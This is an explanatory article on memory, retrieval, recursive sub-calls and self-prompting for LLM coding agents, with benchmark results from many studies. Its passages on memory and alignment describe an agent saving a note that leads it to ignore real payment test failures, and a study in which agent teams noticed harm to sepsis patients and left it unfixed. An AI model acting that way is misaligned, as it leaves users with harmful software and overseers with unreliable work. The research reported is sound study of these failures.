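Suppose the codebase has a function, `format_account_id`, that produces nine-digit account numbers although the documentation specifies ten. At step 60, while the assistant is fixing an unrelated timeout, a maintainer mentions that the function must stay as it is because a customer's system accepts only nine digits.

The context reaches the trigger at about step 75. The model writes a summary that covers the timeout, the tests that still fail and the files to check next. It leaves out the remark about account numbers, which has nothing to do with the current work. Two more compactions follow at about steps 150 and 225. Each starts from the previous summary, so neither can restore the remark.

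At step 260, a user reports that account numbers are one digit short. The assistant opens the function, compares it with the documentation and adds the missing digit. Every test passes because none involves the customer's system. After the next release, that system rejects every record.

The assistant's reasoning at step 260 was sound, given its context. The mistake came at step 75, when the model had to predict what would matter almost 200 steps later. Even a good summariser will lose such remarks over a long project. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given remark, independently of the others, the remark has an 86% chance of surviving three summaries. At this pace, a 30-day month involves about 80 summaries, and the remark has only a 2% chance of surviving them all.

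### Notes and files

A file avoids this repeated rewriting because its text stays the same until something edits it. If the assistant had noted the customer's nine-digit limit in a file at step 61, the three compactions could not have changed that note.

Anthropic's memory tool gives the model commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files, which the developer's software carries out. Anthropic automatically instructs the model to check the memory directory before doing anything else, and to record its progress on the assumption that its context might be reset at any moment. For software projects, the company recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session should start by reading these files and end by updating the log. The agent should mark a feature complete only after a full test, since the next session will rely on the entry.

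In Claude Code, people write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the model saves its own notes about the user, corrections it has received, project decisions that it cannot work out from the code, and where to find outside information. Every session starts by loading an index of the model's notes, up to the first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first. The model opens the detailed files only when it needs them. A warning about `format_account_id` in the index would therefore be in context at step 260, but a warning in a detailed file would help only if the model opened that file.

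OpenAI's *Memories* describes an optional Codex feature that waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then summarises it into local files in the background. OpenAI advises teams to keep mandatory rules in checked-in documentation instead of relying on these memories. Anthropic likewise treats notes as context that the model may fail to follow. A team needs ordinary software to guarantee that a check runs before every commit.

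A model with access to notes may not read them. In one test in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had four relevant notes in its store, working tools to read them and written guidance to use them, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the harness put notes into the context, agents looked up further entries, and in two runs they replaced or deleted a note that their own work had made obsolete. All 12 graded runs passed their tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the notes improve the code.

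### Retrieval from a store

Compaction and notes both require the model to decide in advance what will matter. Retrieval postpones that decision, because the store can hold the complete history:

1. Software splits the saved text into passages. A small model converts each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When the agent has a question, the same model converts the question into an embedding q.
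3. The software compares q with each passage's embedding m.
4. It copies the passages with the highest scores into the context.

A common score is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction:

similarity(q, m) = q·m / (|q| |m|)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the bug report at step 260 has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the maintainer's old remark has (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about user logins has (1, 0). The remark scores 0.96 and the login passage 0.80, so the remark is retrieved first. The search finds the remark because it and the bug report are both about digits in account numbers. If the assistant came to the function during a general clean-up and searched for "duplicate formatting code", the remark might score too low to appear.

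Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, point out that retrieving too few passages can omit something crucial, while retrieving too many distracts the model. Their system retrieves 60 short memories for each question and has the answering model pick out the relevant ones before answering. This filtering raised the system's score from 60.1 to 62.7, as judged by another model.

### Training a model to manage its memory

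The products above mostly rely on instructions to tell a model how to use its memory, but researchers have also trained models to do this with reinforcement learning. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a note counts as good if it leads to a correct answer. After training, the model's weights are fixed again, and its memory is still text.

In *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a document 5,000 tokens at a time. After each chunk it replaces its old memory with a new one of up to 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers from the memory alone. Training applies the reward for the final answer to every memory update that led to it. A model with 14 billion weights scored 80.5% on documents of 7,000 tokens and 71.1% at 3.5 million. Qwen2.5-14B, the model it was built on, read each document in one piece and fell from 75.0% at 7,000 tokens to 2.3% at 896,000.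 The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of reading in chunks.

At 3.5 million tokens there are 700 chunks, so a fact from the first chunk has to survive 699 rewrites. If each rewrite had a 0.1% chance of losing the fact, it would be lost about half the time. The trained model evidently loses very little, but it has the advantage of having the question in its context while it reads. The maintenance assistant lacks this advantage, because what users will report at step 260 is not in its context at step 60.

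Memory-R1 is closer to the assistant's situation because it builds its memory before it gets the question. For each new fact in a conversation, a *memory manager* adds an entry, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. A second model answers questions from the stored entries. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. After training on 152 questions, a system based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.7 with the judge model, compared with 47.8 when an untrained model gave the answers. Yan and colleagues also trained a version to imitate GPT-5's memory decisions and answers, and that version scored 58.8.

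StateLM, the system in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, gives the model the most control. The model can search a long document, read a chunk, write or update a note, reread a note and delete an earlier message from its own context. In a typical cycle, it reads a chunk, saves what matters and deletes the original text. The model decides when to take each step, and its context can shrink as well as grow.

Liu and colleagues trained StateLM in two stages, starting from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. In the first stage, the models imitated Claude Opus 4.1 as it worked with the same tools. The researchers discarded records in which it answered incorrectly or cleared its context too late. The second stage was reinforcement learning on the 8-billion and 14-billion models, with this reward:

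- +1 for a correct answer in the required format
- −0.5 for an incorrect answer in the required format
- −1 for a badly formatted answer or no answer, which includes running out of context or turns

A wrong answer is penalized less than no answer, so training encourages the model to stop reading before it runs out of room. Training compares several attempts at the same question and makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in the better ones. Deletions complicate this, because the final context no longer contains everything the model saw. The software therefore saves a snapshot whenever the model edits its context, and trains the model on a sample of these snapshots.

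The table shows accuracy in percent. The ordinary model had a window of 128,000 tokens. StateLM had 32,000, except on BrowseComp-Plus, where it also had 128,000.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | StateLM-14B after imitation | StateLM-14B after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelQA (questions about novels) | 77.9 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| ∞Bench (multiple choice on long texts) | 75.0 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| LongMemEval-S (past conversations) | 54.1 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
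| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 5.5 | 51.3 | 52.7 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added 0.1 to 1.3 points to the 14-billion-parameter model's scores and at most 2.9 to the smaller one's. The gap on BrowseComp-Plus is very large partly because its inputs average 552,000 tokens and do not fit in the ordinary model's window.

To test whether the tools alone were enough, Liu and colleagues gave them to Qwen3 models with a detailed prompt but without added training. The 14-billion-parameter model answered at most about 30% of the NovelQA and ∞Bench questions correctly, and it often failed because its context overflowed. The much larger Qwen3-235B, also without added training, scored 80.7 and 73.4 with the same tools and a window of 256,000 tokens. Small models seem to need the training, while a large one can do fairly well from instructions. The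 leading companies' products mostly work from instructions too.

These benchmarks leave out a major part of a maintenance project because their facts rarely change, whereas a codebase's plans, file names and bugs change from week to week. *AtomMem* (2026) describes another model trained to create, read, update and delete entries. Removing its ability to update entries lowered performance substantially. Removing deletion made little difference, which the paper attributes to tasks that mainly accumulate non-conflicting facts.

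### Tests with memory on and off

The cleanest test of memory's value is to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without memory. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) did this on 98 coding tasks with Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model. One part of the agent explored the code and another edited it. With memory on, the harness put the explorer's latest finding into every request to the editor. Memory made no measurable difference to the results.

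The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Running the same task twice changed the outcome about one time in five, so chance alone would produce different outcomes in about 20 of the 98 pairs. If those differences are equally likely to favour either condition, a gap of up to about nine tasks could be due to chance. Renor tested only automatic reminders. The agent could write its own notes, but did so in 2 of 16 runs on one computing system and 4 of 32 on another.

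Memory can also make an agent worse. *REM* (2026) compared five models on repository tasks with and without records of earlier work. The records helped models within a certain range of ability but lowered the success rate of the strongest ones. The strongest models may have been able to solve the tasks anyway, so the extra text only distracted them. However, each model had only one run per condition, and given how much noise Renor found, the result needs to be replicated. *REM* recommends a short trial of each model without memory before deciding to use memory.

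*VibeMemBench* (2026) sets out a more careful comparison, which pairs runs by task and random seed and gives both conditions the same context budget. If the budgets differed, a memory system could appear to help only because it gave the model more text.

### Wrong and outdated notes

A bad note can cause the same mistake in every session that uses it. Yan and colleagues give an example from a conversation in which a man called Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained memory manager treated the second adoption as a contradiction. It deleted two true entries about Buddy and added one about Scout, so the store recorded only Scout. The trained manager updated the first entry to include both dogs.

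*Memory-R2* (2026), a later system, tries to prevent such losses with explicit rules. Updates must preserve earlier facts, and the manager may delete an entry only if new information proves it false, "not merely outdated". This protects the entry about Buddy but could leave outdated entries in memory for a codebase. When the team switches database libraries on day fifteen, the manager may keep the entry about converting files to the first library because it was true when the assistant wrote it. A later search might then return that entry without the newer decision.

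Companies offer some protection against outdated notes. Claude Code records when the model last changed a note, and prompts the model to merge or drop stale entries when the index gets long. Anthropic also advises developers to delete memory files that haven't been opened for a long time. But age is an imperfect guide, because the warning about nine-digit account numbers might go unread for weeks and then be essential for fixing a single bug.

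Notes can affect an agent's judgement as well as its knowledge. A 2025 forum essay, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that newly stored beliefs can change how a model applies its goals, and that developers will find it hard to block such beliefs without also blocking useful ones. For example, the maintenance assistant might see a payment test fail twice for no clear reason and save a note that failures in that test are harmless. Its weights and its instruction to keep the tests passing would not change, but every session that loaded the note would be more likely to ignore a real payment bug.

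## Recursive self-querying: models that call themselves

Summaries, notes and retrieval all give the model a selection of the stored text, but in some tasks nearly every line affects the answer. To count how many of 3,000 bug reports concern each part of the program, for example, the maintenance assistant has to read all of them. *Recursive self-querying* divides such a task among many calls to the model, each with its own short context, which together can cover the whole input.

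### Loops, delegation and recursion

Nearly every agent calls its model many times, but the calls can relate to each other in different ways. In the basic agent loop, the assistant would read the reports one after another, adding each to the same context.

In *delegation*, a main agent starts *sub-agents*. Each sub-agent works in a fresh context on a task the main agent describes and returns only its final answer. The assistant could give 60 sub-agents 50 reports each and add up their counts. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an "agent swarm" as a system in which one orchestrator plans the work, creates sub-agents as needed, runs several at once and combines their results.

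In full recursion, a sub-agent can start sub-agents of its own. For example, a sub-agent that receives 50 unusually long reports could divide them among new sub-agents, so the number of levels can depend on the input.

Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used an early form of the idea in 2021 to summarise whole books. Their model summarised short sections, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the book. AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, popularised a looser version. It gave GPT-4 a goal and mostly called it in a loop to choose and carry out the next step. Later systems let the model choose when to make sub-calls and what to ask, but according to Zhang and colleagues, these systems could not handle inputs longer than the model's window.

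### How a recursive language model works

Zhang and colleagues designed the recursive language model, or RLM, to remove that limit. The full prompt never enters the main model's context. The May 2026 revision of their paper gives this procedure:

1. Software opens a Python session and stores the whole prompt there as a variable. The session also contains a function that sends text to a model and returns the answer.
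2. The *root* model, which manages the task, receives only the prompt's length, a short extract and directions for reading the rest.
3. The root writes code, and the software runs it. The code might cut out a slice of the prompt, search for a word, or call a model on every slice in a loop.
4. The software adds the code to the root's context, along with the length and the first part of anything the code printed. Full results stay in variables.
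5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the root marks a variable as the final answer. The software then returns the contents of that variable to the user.

Each turn adds little to the root's context. If a turn adds 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens has room for about 136 turns, and each turn can start thousands of sub-calls. The answer can also be longer than the window, since code assembles it in a variable.

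Making the sub-calls from code also lets a model send any number of requests with a loop of a few lines. An agent with an ordinary sub-agent tool has to write out every request, so 3,000 requests take 3,000 written instructions.

*Recursion depth* is the number of levels of calls below the root. At depth 0, the root can run code but can't make sub-calls. At depth 1, each sub-call is a single ordinary model call. At depth 2 or 3, a sub-call can open its own Python session and make further calls. The default is depth 1, which is a form of delegation, and only depths of 2 or more are recursion in the strict sense.

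### One query, step by step

Zhang and colleagues trace an OOLONG-Pairs query with Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model, as the root model. The input has 787 general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number. The task is to list every pair of users who each have at least one question whose answer is an abbreviation, a description or an abstract concept. The input doesn't mark which questions qualify.

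1. The root prints the first 500 characters to see the format, then splits the text into lines.
2. It writes a loop that sends the lines to sub-calls in batches of 100. Each sub-call assigns every question in its batch to one of six categories. The loop takes 77 seconds.
3. Ordinary code groups the categories by user and finds 131 users who meet the condition.
4. Two nested loops list every pair of these users, which gives 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs, and store the list in a variable.

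The model has to judge each question only once, and ordinary code does the quadratic part, pairing the users, in milliseconds.

The run failed anyway. The root tried to return the stored list, but the software did not accept the attempt. The root then checked the list, rebuilt it several times with more sub-calls, and finally wrote its own answer instead of returning the variable. That answer was wrong, and the run cost $1.12.

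GPT-5 handled a different kind of task much more cheaply, naming the winner of a beauty pageant using 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. It searched the documents by keyword, found a promising one and made a sub-call to read it. Two more sub-calls confirmed the name, and the run cost 8 cents.

### Scores and costs

The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the average cost per task in brackets. The RLM's sub-calls went to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about codebases, and BrowseComp-Plus has research questions about 1,000 documents. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. In the version shown, its input was in a file instead of in its context.

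| Method | CodeQA (23K–4.2M tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6M–11M) | OOLONG (131K) | OOLONG-Pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
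| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 alone scored 0 on BrowseComp-Plus because the input is far too long for its context window, and many CodeQA inputs are also too long. On these two tests, most of the improvement comes from moving the input out of the context. OpenCode did this without the RLM's recursive sub-calls and scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 91.3 for the RLM at depth 1. The difference is four questions out of 150, so the two methods are about equal on that test.

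OOLONG is a better test of sub-calls, because the model has to classify nearly every line. The score rose from 44.0 for GPT-5 alone to 56.0 at depth 1. The test has only 50 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of about 7 points, so some of that gain could be luck. (The paper mostly reports relative gains, and would describe this one as 27%.)

The gain on OOLONG-Pairs, from 0.1 to 58.0 and then 76.0, is much too large to be luck, but sub-calls explain only part of it. The RLM scored 43.9 at depth 0, where it makes no sub-calls. One likely reason is that it can return a long answer from a variable. A pair of user numbers takes roughly ten tokens, so a model that writes out 8,515 pairs has to produce about 85,000 tokens without losing its place. The test therefore measures the ability to produce very long lists as well as to reason about pairs. However, OpenCode could also run code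 on a stored input, and it scored only 4.8.

Average costs were similar to those of other methods, but individual runs varied widely. On OOLONG at depth 2, the average was $1.10 and the standard deviation $3.25. The median RLM run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the root struggled to find an answer raised the average.

Greater depth often hurt Qwen3-Coder. Its CodeQA score fell steadily from 66.0 at depth 0 to 44.0 at depth 3, and its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. But its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.7 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the declines to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder's code contains many more of them than GPT-5's, and at greater depth the sub-calls write code too, so a run can fail in more places. Qwen3-Coder also tended to make thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks until the researchers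 added a warning to its instructions.

### Long reasoning

A model can also use sub-calls for problems that are short to state but long to solve. Each problem in LongCoT-mini consists of many smaller problems, with later steps depending on earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on it with and without hints on how to divide the problems. The hints for the RLM's root were to draw up a plan, send every subproblem to a sub-call and check each answer before using it. When GPT-5.2 ran without the RLM, the hints were adapted to leave out the sub-calls.

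| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 1, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

Without hints, the RLM did far better on logic and chess but far worse on mathematics, where the score dropped from 26.0 to 5.6. The hints suggest a cause, as they instruct the root to delegate the answers because working them out in its own code scores about 0%. So the model had the means to divide the problems but often did not use them well until a person supplied the strategy. With hints, GPT-5.2 without recursion scored 37.0 on mathematics, higher than the RLM's 32.0.

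The large gains on logic and chess may come more from the Python session than from recursion, since code can track a chessboard exactly. The experiment has no depth 0 version to separate the two effects.

### Training a model to be the root

The models in these tests had no training in how to act as the root, and small models do it badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to imitate the larger Qwen3-Coder. They collected 2,250 of Qwen3-Coder's attempts at long-document tasks and kept about 1,000, removing those that scored zero or finished in one turn. They then used a program to correct common mistakes in the rest. In 16% of turns, for example, Qwen3-Coder had misused the command for giving a final answer.

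The training covered only the root's part, on the assumption that answering a sub-call is much like answering any other question. It took 48 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics chip. The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, had a median relative gain of 28% over the untrained model across the four tests, although its training tasks came from a different collection. It also ran more than three times faster because it made fewer mistakes.

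In a second experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion weights as the root on MRCR, the test of finding one of several similar passages. They trained it on conversations of at most 64,000 tokens with two similar passages, and it also improved on conversations of up to a million tokens with eight such passages. This is plausible for an RLM, because code that searches a short conversation often works on a long one too.

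### A replication with mixed results

In March 2026, Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* repeated two of the tests with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On OOLONG, DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 42.1% at depth 1 and fell to 33.7% at depth 2. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2.

DeepSeek's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because it reflects better formatting at least as much as better reading. Wang explains in an appendix that in the run that scored 0, the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. The OOLONG inputs were also at most about 65,000 tokens long, half the length used in the original experiment, and Kimi K2 could evidently handle them without help.

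On S-NIAH, the search for a single fact, both models scored 100% alone. At depth 1, DeepSeek scored 85% and Kimi K2 90%. At depth 2, DeepSeek scored 70%. Its average time rose from 3.6 seconds alone to 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one failed run, DeepSeek was asked to find the "magic numbers" in the text. It answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because nuclei with that many protons or neutrons are especially stable. It apparently drew on its training instead of the input.

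Each condition had one run of 20 questions, so the drop from 100% to 85% is a difference of three questions. The slowdown is too large to be chance. In the original software, each sub-call waits for the previous one to finish, and Zhang and colleagues expect that running them at the same time would avoid much of the delay.

### Whether recursion causes the gains

In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) reran the RLM with and without sub-calls and concluded that recursion is not the main source of its gains. Their results differ from the original ones. Each cell below gives the score without sub-calls, followed by the score at depth 1.

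| Model and test | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 → 62.0 | 65.2 → 59.5 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 → 91.3 | 89.7 → 86.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 → 56.0 | 50.5 → 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 → 56.0 | 53.8 → 59.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 → 44.7 | 36.3 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 → 48.0 | 39.1 → 45.7 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the two teams found opposite effects from sub-calls for both models, so the true effect there is probably small. Sub-calls helped in every comparison only on OOLONG. This fits the tasks, because a keyword search can find a function or a document but can't reliably tell what kind of question each line contains. Apple's team did not run OOLONG-Pairs, where the original paper found the clearest benefit from depth.

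Alizadeh and colleagues also found that the RLM often did worse than the plain model on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens. It helped less with long dialogues and documents, where understanding the whole text matters more than finding a passage.

Their alternative is to run eight attempts and choose one. The software keeps the attempts that reached the most common answer, then picks among them using the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With GPT-5 and no sub-calls, this scored 74.1 on CodeQA, 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and 60.7 on OOLONG, all higher than the scores from a single RLM run. With sub-calls, the OOLONG score rose to 65.5, but the other two fell. The eight attempts run in parallel, so they take about as long as one but use roughly eight times the computation.

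### What depth adds in theory

The experiments stop at depth 3. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove what a model could compute with no limit on depth. Their recursive model generates text and has two special commands. *Call* pauses the current context and opens a fresh one for a subtask, and *return* closes that context and passes only its answer back. Paused contexts can wait in ordinary storage, so the scarce resource is the length S of the longest single context. The main theorem is:

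TIME(2^O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S. The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with contexts of length proportional to S, where the infinity signs mean that recursion depth and the total number of tokens are unlimited. Without recursion, a model with the same context can only solve problems that take at most about S² steps.

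One proof treats a computer's run as a series of questions about what each memory cell contains at each step. To answer a question about step t, a call needs the contents of a few cells at step t − 1, so it makes a sub-call for each. Every context then holds only the input, a step number and a cell number. Contexts stay short even for a run of a trillion steps, because a number up to a trillion has only 40 binary digits.

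The theorem requires the input to fit in each context that needs it, so recursion in this sense does not help a model read a text longer than its window. The recursion depth may have to grow as large as the number of steps, and calls may repeat the same subtasks many times unless software saves the answers. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. It also assumes that no call makes a mistake. If each call is right 99.9% of the time and an answer depends on 1,000 of them, all 1,000 are right only about 37% of the time.

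A second theorem shows that a recursive model with a fixed number of levels can solve exactly the same problems as a single context with repeated summaries. In theory, then, recursion has an advantage over compaction only if its depth grows with the problem. But the theorem does not cover everything an RLM does, because an RLM also keeps its prompt and results in a Python session outside any context.

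Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, with 3 billion weights, to call itself. It solved logic puzzles by trying a value for one variable and calling itself on the simpler puzzle that remained. It answered 98% of easy puzzles correctly, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model without this training, scored 88%, 65% and 51%, and guessing would give 50%. A fairer comparison used equally small models, all trained to reproduce a solver's search on a 4×4 Go board. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% correctly, compared with 1.0% for a model that wrote the whole search in one context.

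### Learning from isolated contexts

A separate context might also change what a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues trained small networks to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One network received the whole calculation as a single text, while the other received only the current subproblem, so it had no access to the surrounding addition while squaring 4.

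Both networks were at least 99.6% accurate on calculations up to the longest training length. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times that length, the recursive network was still 99.6% accurate, but the other network's accuracy fell to 14.2%. Beyond five times that length, the recursive network was 76.4% accurate and the other was 9.7% accurate.

To find the cause, the researchers planted false clues. In one test, a number from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer during training but not afterwards. The network that saw everything gave this number as its answer in 92.7% of the new cases and was right in 7.0%. The recursive network, which could not see the number at the relevant moment, was right in 87.3%.

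The experiments used six-layer networks and artificial arithmetic, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to its size in a large commercial model. The mechanism may still matter for agents, because a long history gives a model many irrelevant patterns to rely on. A sub-call that contains one function and one question leaves out most of them.

### Sub-agents in products

Commercial coding tools already use delegation. Claude Code, for instance, lets users define sub-agents that work in separate contexts. The Chinese company Moonshot went further and trained its model Kimi K2.5 to delegate. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi K2.5 is the only industrial system it covers whose developer has disclosed using reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator.

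In this training, creating a sub-agent is one of the actions available to the policy, like running a command, so the model can learn from rewards when to delegate. Moonshot reports that K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. These figures don't measure the quality of the work. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

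Some evidence suggests that a good orchestrator improves results. *SwarmResearch* (2026) compared an orchestrator and its coding sub-agents with CORAL, an earlier multi-agent system, on 15 open-ended optimisation tasks. Both used Claude Code with a budget of $50 per task. The orchestrated system did better on 10 tasks and equally well on 2. In a separate test, the orchestrator only had to choose which earlier solution a sub-agent should build on. MiniMax-M2.5, an open model, struggled even with that, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator and kept MiniMax-M2.5 for the sub-agents.

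Delegation also creates a new way to lose information. Suppose the maintenance assistant still has the maintainer's remark about nine-digit account numbers in its context. It calls a sub-agent to make `format_account_id` match the documentation but does not pass on the remark. The sub-agent adds the tenth digit and reports success. Its context then disappears, along with anything it found but left out of its report.

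### Why teams of agents check less

Dividing a project among agents can also leave nobody responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine agents using the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message each other.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that costs an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

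The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

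Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for testing reduced the difference to 18.4 points, also adjusting for noticing harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempts to fix the harm reduced it to 3.9. Teams did check less, but the largest drop came from adjusting for attempted fixes. Agents often saw a failure and left it alone because it lay outside their own part of the work.

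This evidence has some weaknesses. The model that labelled the records had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The study also did not test models from other companies.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. If the maintenance assistant divides the database migration among sub-agents,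 it should similarly put one of them in charge of testing the complete program, with permission to fix whatever fails.

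## Self-prompting on simulated rewards

*Self-prompting on simulated rewards* is meant to make a frozen model better at a task it has just failed, without any training. Long contexts, notes and sub-calls give the model more material to work with, but they don't make it better at that task. In self-prompting, the model makes an attempt, a model scores it, and software adds the attempt and its score to the next prompt. After several rounds, the context contains the earlier attempts and their scores, which should help with the next attempt.

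Suppose the maintenance assistant's full test suite takes six hours to run. The assistant could write a patch, have a model rate it from 0 to 10, and write another patch with the first one and its rating in the context. Twenty rounds might take half an hour. The ratings help only if they tend to match how the patches would do on the tests.

### Where scores come from and how systems use them

A score can come from the environment, as when a test passes or a game ends, from a separate judge model that reads and grades the attempt, or from the same model grading its own work under a different prompt. Scores from a model are simulated rewards. A test run adds new information about the code, whereas a judge can only draw conclusions from the text in its prompt and from its training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about critiques, which do not become external evidence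 just because a separate call produced them.

Systems use scores in three ways. The simplest, called *best-of-N*, is to make several attempts and keep the one with the highest score. In the second, the model turns the score into written advice for the next attempt. In the third, software shows the model its earlier attempts with their raw scores. Scores from any source can be used in any of these ways, so a good result with scores from the environment doesn't show that a model's own scores would work as well.

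### Self-Refine, Reflexion and tree search

*Self-Refine* (2023) uses three prompts to make one model write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise the answer using that feedback. The model repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition. The method uses no numerical score or outside check.

*Reflexion* (2023) starts from a result in the environment, such as a failed test, and has the model write a short explanation of what went wrong. The explanation goes into the context for the next attempt. After 12 rounds, this raised success on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator, by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. The paper also reports gains of 20% on questions that require several facts and up to 11% on Python problems.

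Written advice can give too much weight to a single result. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 routine tasks, each with a reliable tool and a less reliable one. In one condition, the reliable tool had just failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool, with the complete record of hundreds of earlier runs in its context. It chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases when given the lesson and 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead. Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect, while the five Claude and GPT models showed little or none. A different writing instruction, which was the same after successes and failures and let the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate across the 11 models to 3.1%.

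One remedy is to learn from several attempts at once. In *TextualRL* (2026), Huai, Zhou and colleagues compare a group of attempts at the same task before proposing a change to the agent's instructions. They keep the change only if it does well on separate validation tasks. Across six benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 24.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 15.3 for Qwen3.8-27B.

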